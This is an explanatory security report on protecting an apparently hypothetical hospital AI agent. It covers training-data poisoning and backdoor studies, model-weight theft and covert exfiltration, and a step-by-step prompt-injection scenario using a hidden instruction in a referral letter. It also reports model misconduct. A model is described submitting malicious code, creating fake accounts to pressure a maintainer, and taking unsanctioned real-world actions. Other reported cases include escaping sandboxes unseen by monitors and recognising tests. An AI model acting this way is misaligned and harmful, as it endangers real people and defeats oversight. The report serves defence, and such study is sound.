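Hashes can stop some, but not all, attacks on web data. Many public image datasets are only lists of links. When a listed domain expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the images, which researchers call split-view poisoning. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images, at about $60. If the dataset's curators publish a hash with each link, anyone who downloads the images can detect the swap.

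Hashes don't protect against frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a page just before a scheduled snapshot. The snapshot then contains the edit, even if volunteers remove it from the live page an hour later. According to an analysis cited by the NSA, attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia could defend against this by taking snapshots of pages in random order or holding back edits for review.

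An ordinary web crawl has no trusted original to compare it with. The NSA suggests accepting an item only if it appears on many different websites, although this would also discard accurate information that appears on only one. The agency advises organisations not to use web-crawled data if they can't check it properly.

### The 250-document study

In earlier experiments on poisoned training data, researchers assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 percent. For a large model that means millions of documents, so the threat seemed to shrink as models grew. In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption.

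For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained 36 of the models on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data and trained three models for each combination of model size, data amount and number of poisoned documents.

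The documents planted a backdoor in the model, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here the trigger was a keyword, and the model responded to it with gibberish. The team measured how unpredictable the output became, on a scale where a rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, producing a rise of more than 200, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

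When the team fine-tuned two existing models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the training data. For Llama, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These results have limits. Gibberish is easy to plant and does little damage, and the largest model was about a thirtieth the size of the example operator's. The team didn't give its pretrained models the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic also considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit first and the defender can then inspect the data and the model. It adds that getting documents into a developer's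 dataset was always the harder part for an attacker.

### Why "less than 1 percent" is no safeguard

Suppose a supplier assures the example operator that less than 1 percent of its data comes from untrusted sources. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 400-billion-parameter model trains on 8 trillion tokens, and 1 percent of that is 80 billion. The poisoned documents in the study averaged 1,680 tokens, so the untrusted part has room for

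80,000,000,000 ÷ 1,680 ≈ 48 million documents

That is about 190,000 times as many as the study needed. To leave no room for 250 such documents, the untrusted share would have to be below

250 × 1,680 ÷ 8,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000005%

No supplier knows its sources that precisely. It is also unknown whether 250 documents would be enough for a model of this size. But even if the attack needed 250,000, they would fit easily into the 1 percent.

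Random inspection doesn't help much either. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the operator has 8 billion documents. A team that read a million of them at random would have about a 3 percent chance of seeing even one of the 250 planted documents. Filters check every document, but they have to be extremely good. If a filter catches 99 percent of planted documents, an attacker can still get 250 through by planting 25,000.

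### What later studies confirmed and limited

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many planted comments would survive the journey from a web page to a training set. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4 percent. In a simulation, 71.9 percent of comments placed there survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5 percent of those survived the filters of one open dataset:

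0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training set, which is feasible with automated software. That figure may be too high, because it includes pages with no comment section, which an attacker would skip. Without them, the number falls to about 6,300. But both numbers could be too low, because they start from pages that the crawler had already collected, and real websites block some automated posts.

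Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor can survive even the training that turns a raw model into a working agent. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the training text for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned each into an agent using only clean data. When a request contained the trigger, an ordinary-looking file path, the largest agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of prompts, compared with 13.1 percent for the smallest. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a capability test would not have revealed the backdoor.

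However, 0.1 percent was about 500,000 documents in this experiment. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a different, weaker trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command for only 1.4 percent of prompts. The figure of 250 therefore shouldn't be treated as a general threshold. Making a finished agent take a harmful action seems to require far more poisoned documents than making a raw model produce gibberish, though still a small share of the data.

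Graf and colleagues found an apparently opposite effect of model size. They planted a preference for one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and instruction training removed more of it in larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, the shift towards the planted brand fell from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The most likely explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that a general preference influences many ordinary answers, which clean training can correct, while a backdoor stays inactive unless the trigger appears.

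The share of poison does matter for general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger fractions of the training data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

damage ≈ C × (poisoned share)ᵃ

Both C and the exponent a varied with the model's size and the length of training. The exponent determines how much cleaning the data helps. Cutting the poisoned share to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth if a is 2, but only to about a third if a is 0.5, which the theory also allows.

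Retrieval needs the least poison of all. The 2026 survey reports an attack called PoisonedRAG, which succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with five malicious documents per target question. The attacker does need a way to put documents into the store, so the operator should know exactly who can add to it. (Instructions hidden in retrieved text are a separate problem, for the application layer.)

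### Official guidance, and the danger of watching one kind of data

The May 2025 joint guidance recommends ten practices: reliable sources with provenance records, integrity checks, signatures, trusted infrastructure, classification with access control, encryption, secure storage, privacy techniques, secure deletion and regular risk assessments. They are a good minimum for operators, and most are familiar from ordinary IT security.

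Some of the more specific advice needs correcting. The NSA suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" poisoned samples if there are few of them, but this would not have stopped the backdoor in the experiments that Souly and colleagues published five months later. The advice still makes sense for the general damage that Halder and colleagues measured. The guidance also suggests that an abrupt change in a model's performance points to an attack, and a gradual one to drift (the real world moving away from the training data). However, a backdoor causes neither kind of change until someone uses the trigger.

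The guidance advises buyers to consider requiring certificates that data is free of *known* compromised material. This is reasonable, but such a certificate covers only what the supplier has discovered. NCSC-NZ states that attackers are already poisoning training data, although it names no victim or dataset.

*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, Atlantic Council, 2025) warns against focusing on whichever kind of data is in fashion. Policymakers focused on training data around 2017 and more recently on model weights, and rules written for one kind can leave the others exposed. Sherman lists seven components: training data, testing data, models, their architectures, their weights, and two kinds of software connection, APIs and SDKs. Existing controls such as encryption and access restrictions cover most of the risks to these components, but not poisoning or backdoors. For those,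 Sherman recommends better filtering and testing, along with "Know Your Supplier" checks similar to banks' checks on customers.

The argument is convincing, and it also applies to the list of seven components. Sherman mentions users' uploads and system logs but doesn't include them or retrieval stores in the list, and leaves agents out of the analysis for simplicity. For a hospital, the retrieval store and the logs are probably the most sensitive data in the system.

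### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets data-governance duties for high-risk AI systems. Providers must document where their data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it, and check it for gaps and biases. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These duties mainly concern data quality. Article 15 covers the duty to guard against data poisoning.

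These duties do not apply yet. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, an amending regulation postponed the date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and left the data-governance obligations unchanged. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Governance Signal's *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty*. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU mostly gained time.

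If the example operator sells to hospitals in the EU, its date depends on what the agent is for. An agent that ranks emergency patients by urgency belongs to the first group. One that counts as a medical device and needs outside assessment probably belongs to the second, and one that only drafts letters may belong to neither.

Article 10 covers data for training, validation and testing, so it appears not to apply to records that the agent only looks up. Privacy law still protects those records. The Act's logging duties start on the same delayed dates and require providers to keep logs for at least six months, which conflicts with the advice to delete logs quickly. The operator may be able to follow both by keeping a list of which records the agent opened, when and for whom, and deleting the text of questions and answers sooner.

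### The evidence the operator needs

For hospital records, the main control is a permission check outside the model. The software should pass the doctor's identity to the record store, which returns only records that this doctor may see. The agent should not have an account that can open every record, because protection would then depend on the model to withhold some of them. Each hospital should have its own store. Developers who need realistic test data should get copies with codes in place of names, while the hospital keeps the table that links codes to names. These copies still need protection, because a rare diagnosis and a date can be enough to identify someone.

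The operator can test this control thoroughly. If it serves 40 hospitals, there are 40 × 39 = 1,560 pairings in which a user at one hospital requests a record from another, and a program can test them all before each release. The operator can also put an invented patient in each hospital's store and check whether that name appears in another hospital's answers, which would indicate a leak.

No comparable test exists for web data, because nobody can list every trigger an attacker might have chosen. The operator can still measure its filters by adding 1,000 harmless, marked documents to the raw data and counting how many get through. If 20 do, the filters catch 98 percent of that kind of text, and an attacker would have to plant 12,500 similar documents to get 250 through. The operator must remove the marked documents that remain before training. It can also remove readers' comments, as Graf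 and colleagues suggest, to block the attack route they studied.

| Claim | Evidence | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model trained on the approved web data | Log of signature checks at the start of the run | Whether the approved data was sound |
| Every batch has a known source | Ledger, with a sample traced back to the source | What happened before collection |
| Filters remove planted text | Survival rate of the marked documents | Text unlike the marked documents |
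| Users see only the records they may open | All 1,560 cross-hospital tests; tests of permissions within each hospital | Misuse by someone with permission |
| Only approved staff add reference documents | List of editors, compared with the log of additions | A mistake or a bribe |
| A deleted record is gone | Search of the store, index and logs; expiry date of backups | Text already copied into letters |

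The operator also needs a plan for poisoned data it discovers late. It can remove a false document from the retrieval store within minutes and use the log to find the doctors who received answers based on it. Removing a poisoned batch from the model may mean repeating the whole training run, which in the earlier example took 90 days and 116,640 megawatt-hours. If the operator recorded when each batch entered training and saved copies of the model along the way, it can restart from the last copy made before the poisoned batch entered. Restarting this way avoids little retraining if the operator mixed the batch evenly through the run, so it should hold back data from new or doubtful suppliers until the final weeks.

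## The model development layer

Checkpoints, the saved copies of a model that let the operator restart a poisoned training run, can also be stolen. If the operator saves one every hour during a 90-day run, it ends up with 2,160, and the later ones are worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. Deleting them would reduce the risk of theft but make tampering harder to undo.

The operator therefore has to treat secrecy and integrity as separate goals. The table lists what it has to protect between the raw data and a released model. (The build pipeline is the set of automated steps that turn code and checkpoints into the files that serve hospitals.)

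| Asset | If someone steals it | If someone alters it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | They can run the model without its safeguards | Hospitals use a model that nobody tested |
| Training code | A competitor learns how to build the model | The code can plant a backdoor |
| Checkpoints | Nearly as bad as losing the weights | A restarted run continues from a corrupted state |
| Evaluation results | Attackers learn which attacks worked | A model that failed appears to have passed |
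| Credentials | A thief can reach everything else in this table | An intruder gains the right to approve changes |
| Build pipeline | Attackers learn which outside software to target | Every release contains the attacker's change |

A control against theft may not prevent tampering, and vice versa. A thief who copies signed weights gets a working model with a valid signature. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the weights, but it does not remove a backdoor introduced during training.

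### From RAND's catalogue to newer guidance

In 2024, RAND listed 38 attack routes in nine categories, including stolen passwords, wiretaps, compromised suppliers and bribery. Five routes are specific to AI. One is distillation, in which an attacker trains a copy on the model's answers without access to the weights. The experts RAND consulted agreed that the feasibility of these five was especially uncertain. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they hold the result of all the expensive training in one file.

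Later guidance by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues lists 44 routes for stealing know-how. Participants in their study rated the human routes, such as careless conversation, as highly feasible for every class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, stealing two years' worth of ideas would cut a competitor's computing needs to an eighth. The main remedy they propose is compartmentalisation, so that few people know the whole recipe.

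To protect integrity, RAND's 2026 guide includes signing and version control in all four phases of a system's life. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) also covers attacks on model repositories, training infrastructure and the outside software models depend on.

### Isolation and fewer copies

The training cluster should have no direct route to the internet. Researchers can reach it through a gateway, and outside software can enter through an internal store after it has been checked. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues would also ban interactive programming on any machine that holds protected weights, so every program would have to pass tests and be signed before running there. This would slow research a lot, and it goes beyond the operator's SL3 target. The operator could still apply the rule to the servers that handle hospitals'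 requests, where nobody needs to experiment.

The operator can keep hourly checkpoints for two days and weekly ones for the rest of the run, which leaves about 60 copies instead of 2,160. If it discovers a poisoned batch late, it loses at most an extra week of training. It should also delete the copies on the two research machines. Researchers can instead query the model through an interface that returns answers and measurements but not the model file.

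### How long a theft takes

An outbound limit caps how much data can leave the site. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot have sent out more than that, whatever the method. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Anthropic uses such limits.

The operator's weights take up 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, but companies often run models at one byte per parameter, and a thief would probably take the smaller version:

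400 billion × 1 byte = 400 GB

At 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) a second: 400 GB ÷ 1.25 GB/s = 320 seconds, or about 5 minutes

At 1 megabyte a second: 400 GB ÷ 1 MB/s = 400,000 seconds, or about 4.6 days

The limit doesn't prevent the theft, but it gives the operator time to notice. Staff who read the logs once a day would almost certainly miss a five-minute transfer, but would have at least four chances to catch the slower one. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, express this as a formula:

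chance that the theft succeeds = (1 − p)ᵀ

Here p is the chance of detection per day and T is the number of days the theft takes. If p is 10 percent, a thief who needs 4.6 days still succeeds 61 percent of the time.

Compression makes theft easier. Companies can't compress a model very far before it becomes slow or inaccurate, but a thief can compress it much further and repair the damage later with extra training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter. After they retrained it on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of its original training data, its accuracy on a standard multiple-choice exam was only 1.6 percent lower than before compression. If this worked equally well on the operator's model, the file would shrink to 57.5 gigabytes.

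| Outbound limit | Time for 400 GB | Time for 57.5 GB | Chance that the compressed theft succeeds (p = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 5 minutes | 46 seconds | Nearly 100% |
| 1 megabyte a second | 4.6 days | 16 hours | 93% |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 463 days | 67 days | 0.1% |

Compression may not work equally well in every case. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to 1.52 bits per parameter and retrained on far less text, scored only 48.5 percent on the same exam, where guessing would score 25 percent. But larger models seemed easier to compress. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might still work at 0.1 bits per parameter, although they base this on how closely the restored weights matched the originals, not on exam scores. At that rate, the operator's model would fit into 5 gigabytes, which would take less than six days to transfer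 out even at 10 kilobytes a second.

The lowest limit in the table is practical for a service that sends only text. If the hospitals receive 100,000 two-kilobyte answers a day, the service sends an average of 2.3 kilobytes a second, which leaves room for busy hours. Text also compresses much better than weights, so the operator could compress the answers and lower the limit further. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's hidden reasoning from its answers before the answers are sent. They also want hardware to enforce the limit, because an intruder could change a software setting.

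Several things can defeat the estimate:

- **Several channels.** Ten connections with a limit of 1 megabyte a second each would let out 400 gigabytes in 11 hours, so the limit has to apply to the total.
- **The second site.** The fast link that could copy the weights to the standby servers would bypass the limit. The operator should carry the weights there on an encrypted drive, as Thiergart and colleagues require for large transfers, and set a limit at that site too.
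- **Physical removal.** A stolen drive doesn't use the network at all. Only the locked cabinets, drive encryption and escorts in the hardware layer help here.
- **Ordinary answers.** An intruder who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in replies to fake accounts.

A thief with 1,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, could extract 300 kilobytes a day by hiding the weights in 1 percent of that text. At that rate, even the 57.5-gigabyte file would take more than 500 years to steal. If each account also received half an hour of speech a day, the theft would take about 13 months. The operator should therefore recalculate its limit before it adds voice or images. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* also recommends requiring every outgoing message to match an incoming request.

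Brown and colleagues tested three further defences: making weights harder to compress, making them harder for an intruder to find, and marking them with a hidden watermark. They prefer the watermark because it is cheap and reasonably hard to remove. It can help the operator prove that a stolen model is its own, but it doesn't prevent theft.

### Two-person approval and insiders

No single employee should be able to export, decrypt or replace the weights. The operator can divide the decryption key among five people so that any two of them, but no one alone, can reconstruct it. NIST's catalogue advises rotating such duties to make collusion harder.

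A rule that two people must approve each request can fail without collusion. An administrator who can create accounts may be able to approve their own request from a second account, so the approval system and the training cluster need different administrators. Busy colleagues may also approve requests without checking them. To test for this, the operator can submit an export request with an obviously bad reason and see whether anyone refuses it.

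Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five tiers, with more vetting and monitoring at each higher tier. People in the lowest tier get basic checks, while those in the top two are also interviewed, along with their references. A company of the operator's size can check references, remove access on the day someone leaves, and keep logs that the people they record can't edit. NIST notes that personnel records can help reveal a disgruntled employee but raise privacy concerns, so a lawyer should help decide who may use them.

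AI agents that write code or run experiments should also be counted as insiders. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that sabotages research or copies itself to outside systems as a distinct insider threat, although their draft contains no measures specific to it. The operator should give each coding agent its own account, with no access to the weights file and no approval rights.

### Signed files, bills of materials and reproducible builds

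AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a hacking test in July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, but a criminal could direct a model to do the same. Training code usually relies on hundreds of outside packages, and any of them could be the target. The operator should pin each package to an exact version, keep its own copies, and wait a couple of weeks before adopting updates that aren't urgent.

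The operator can sign a finished model much as a supplier signs a batch of data. The build pipeline computes a hash of every file in the release, two people approve the list of hashes, and a hardware device that holds the private key signs the list. A server does not load the model if its files do not match the signed hashes.

The evaluation report should include the same hashes. Otherwise the operator can't show that the model it released is the one it tested. As with data, a signature can't reveal tampering that happened before signing, so the pipeline also has to check signatures on the training code and checkpoints.

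A model's bill of materials lists the datasets, code, outside packages and any earlier model used to build it. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for AI models. If someone finds a flaw in a package, the operator can search the list instead of asking every engineer. The pipeline should generate the list automatically, because people forget to update lists they write by hand.

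Many older model files use Python's pickle format, which can run a program as soon as someone loads the file. The safetensors format stores only numbers and a short description of them. The operator should accept outside models only in safetensors or a similar format, or convert them on an isolated machine. A safe format keeps malicious programs out, but the numbers can still contain a backdoor.

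A build is reproducible if two separate machines produce identical files from the same code. An intruder then has to compromise both machines to change the result unnoticed. Comparing the files works well for ordinary software but not for a large training run. Computers round off when they add decimals, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result, and that order varies when thousands of chips share the work. Repeating the run would also double its energy use.

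The operator can instead repeat a single hour of the run between two checkpoints and see whether the results agree within a small tolerance. This uses about 54 megawatt-hours, and the operator has to do it within two days, before the hourly checkpoints expire. If someone tampered with the run during only one hour, ten random checks would have only about a 0.5 percent chance of including that hour, so the operator should choose hours that looked odd in the logs.

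### Testing before release

Testing is a security control if a bad result can stop or restrict a release. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. The example operator should run its capability tests early enough to revise its SL3 target before a release.

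Red-teaming means attacking one's own system as an adversary would. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a forbidden response. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that a rate measured in one session may not be reproducible, so testers should repeat the attempts many times. They also argue that the attempts have to suit the application. For example, a low rate on general questions is weak evidence that an agent that handles prescriptions is secure.

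Finding no failures doesn't prove that none exist. A common statistical rule for independent tests gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests

If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent. But this estimate applies only to inputs like those in the tests, and attackers look for unusual ones. It also depends on the model behaving the same way after release.

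That assumption has become much weaker. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96 percent of cases, according to ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI research. If the same share applied to the operator's 1,000 tests, only 40 would lack signs of suspicion, and those 40 would support a bound of only 7.5 percent. Even that bound may be too low, because a model can notice a test without writing it down. The same research found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes.

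A model can consider that a situation may be a test without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring whether behaviour changes. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice the model made in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 96 percent should therefore lower confidence in good test results, but nobody can yet calculate by how much.

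*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The operator should likewise not dismiss a failed test because the model seemed to know it was a test.

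Testing a model can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was its normal practice at the time. In four other incidents, Anthropic found that a partner's test environment was connected to the open internet by mistake, although Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. The operator should therefore check from the outside that its test machines are isolated, rather than rely on the configuration file.

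Monitoring is an imperfect backup. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox (an environment that restricts what a model can reach), 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The tested version had its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64 percent of all runs. The monitor had access only to the model's actions, and it caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

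Outside testers add independence, but each one who gets access to an unreleased model is another possible route for theft. RUSI (2026), a London defence think tank, worked with 39 experts to match types of access with their risks. For most tests, outsiders can send requests to the model on the operator's servers without receiving the model file. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is still necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It recommends staged releases, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. The example operator could start with two hospitals and require new authorisation before each expansion.

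### What the laboratories and the EU Code promise

The leading laboratories publish their own rules for when a model needs stronger protection. Developers can also follow the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's security commitments cover the most capable models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has refused.

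| Document | Main security commitment | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, activated in May 2025 | Includes two-person approval for access to weights and outbound limits | Criminals and most other non-state groups, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Security controls before the release of a model with "High" capability | Its own categories, without RAND levels |
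| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | Recommends a RAND level for each dangerous capability, from SL2 for help with biological weapons to SL4 for automating AI research | Those that the RAND level covers |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | A written security goal and measures to meet it | Non-state outsiders, insiders and any others the developer expects |

Google DeepMind's document is the easiest to compare with an outside scale, and Anthropic's is the most specific about what it excludes. Developers revise these documents often (Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026), so a customer should ask which version applies to the model it is buying.

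A written commitment is not evidence that a company meets it. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates, without an audit, that security at the leading companies is at roughly SL3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders but not states. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked developing audit protocols for AI companies seventh among their priorities, which suggests that customers can't yet expect a standard protocol. Outside testing is also partly voluntary. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released that model without sending it to AISI, for the first time.

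The Code could matter to the example operator even though it isn't a leading laboratory. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is six calculations per parameter per token:

6 × 400 billion × 8 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵

If the operator offers its model in the EU, it is above the threshold. The Code's measures include a register of every device and location that holds the weights, background checks on staff with access, and protection against a model copying itself out. A signatory may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims. The Code's security commitment exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, and the operator's model may well qualify. Even with the exemption, theft or tampering would be just as harmful to the operator or its hospitals, so the operator should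 keep the register anyway.

### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, RAND sees no further value in securing particular copies. The Code's security commitment also ends at that point. The outbound limit and the divided key become unnecessary for that model, but they are still needed for unreleased versions and the know-how behind them.

Integrity matters more when a model is released openly, because anyone can upload an altered copy under a similar name. The developer should publish signed hashes, and users should check them. Testing also has to cover altered versions, because users can retrain an open model to remove its refusals. The developer should do the same retraining before release and measure what the resulting model can do. Once the files are public, the developer can't recall them if it discovers a problem, and it can't monitor how people use them.

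If the example operator built its agent on someone else's open model instead of training its own, it would avoid most of the cost of protecting weights. It would still have to protect any version it trained further for hospitals, and it would be relying on a model trained on data it never saw.

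## The application layer

A hospital buys an agent from the example operator and never handles the model's weights. To build the agent, the operator has connected the model to tools (a record search, a calendar, email), given it permission to use them, and exposed it to documents and thousands of users. A model that behaved well in every test before release can still cause harm if its email tool can send to any address.

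The application can also make a model safer. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test with single harmful requests in seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that an application gives a model), 5.3 percent of the model's answers failed. With the same weights and the system prompt of Anthropic's chat product, 0.5 percent failed, and refusals of harmless requests rose only from zero to 0.34 percent. A safety figure for a model therefore doesn't carry over to a product built on it, and the operator has to measure the safety of the product itself.

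### One hidden instruction, step by step

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that a model reads, so that the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text. Training teaches the model to obey some parts of that text and only read others, but nothing enforces the separation.

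Suppose a hospital receives a referral letter as a PDF. The letter contains instructions, in white text on the white page, to collect other patients' records and email them to an outside address. A secretary, who can't see this text, asks the agent to summarise the letter and book an appointment.

| Stage | If nothing stops the attack | Control that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Software copies all the text, including the white text | Compare the copied text with the visible page; hold the letter if they differ |
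| Reading | The model reads the hidden instruction beside the secretary's request | A model without tools reads the letter and passes on a short form |
| Decision | The model treats the instruction as part of its task | Training against injection |
| Search | The agent requests other patients' records | The record store releases only the referred patient's record |
| Sending | The agent tells the email tool to send the records | This task has no email tool, or a person must approve the message |
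| Departure | The message leaves the hospital | A check finds patient numbers and an unknown address |
| Repetition | The attacker sends a hundred more letters | The first refused search raises an alarm; a limit caps the records opened per hour |

Most of these controls are ordinary software and would work even if the model were completely fooled, but they can share a weakness. If one program, often called a gateway, checks both the record searches and the emails, a single bug in it could disable both checks.

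### How often injection succeeds

VentureBeat and *Prompt Injection Robustness* report Anthropic's tests of its own models from early 2026, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* covers a model from July. In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor tested models from several developers in November on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio.

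| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt | 78.6%; 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Browser, 148 scenarios | 80.4%; 7.4% with safeguards | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
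| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser, 148 scenarios | 0.7%; 0% with safeguards | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark by the firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.2 | Office tasks, five attempts per case | 10.0% each | PromptArmor |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Office tasks, five attempts per case | 2.4% | PromptArmor |
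| Grok 4.5 | Office tasks, five attempts per case | 91.4% | PromptArmor |

Models have improved a lot within a year, but the setting matters about as much as the model. Opus 5 resisted every attack in the 129 scenarios of Anthropic's browser test but failed in a tenth of PromptArmor's cases. Chance doesn't explain the gap, since no failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.3 percent. The two tests used different tasks and attacks. PromptArmor also sells AI security and benefits from a high failure rate, while Anthropic benefits from a low one. OpenAI has admitted, according to The Decoder, that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

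Repeated attempts help the attacker, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. With an independent 17.8 percent chance per attempt, eight attempts on Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface would have brought the success rate to 79 percent. Reaching that rate took 200 attempts, probably because some scenarios resist almost everything while others fail early. Safeguards also did much better in some tests than in others. They stopped about nine-tenths of the browser attacks on Opus 4.6 that would otherwise have succeeded, but only about a quarter of those that would have succeeded within 200 attempts in the graphical interface. A hospital told that a filter blocks 90 percent of attacks should therefore ask how many attempts the attacker had.

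None of these figures covers the example operator's own model. Until the operator has tested it with hospital letters, it is safer to assume PromptArmor's average of 34.9 percent across 21 models than the best scores.

### Identity and least privilege

The agent needs its own identity. If it logs in with a secretary's password, the hospital can't tell which of them opened a record, and can't stop the agent without locking out the secretary. Each request should name both, as in "the agent, acting for this secretary, on this referral". The gateway can issue a credential that works only for that task and expires after a few minutes. The gateway should store the credential and attach it to approved requests, so that the credential never reaches the model.

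Least privilege means granting only the access that a task requires. An agent handling a referral needs access to the letter, one patient's record and the free appointments, but it doesn't need outside email or the right to delete anything. The agent's rights should also never exceed those of the person it acts for, as with the permission checks on hospital records.

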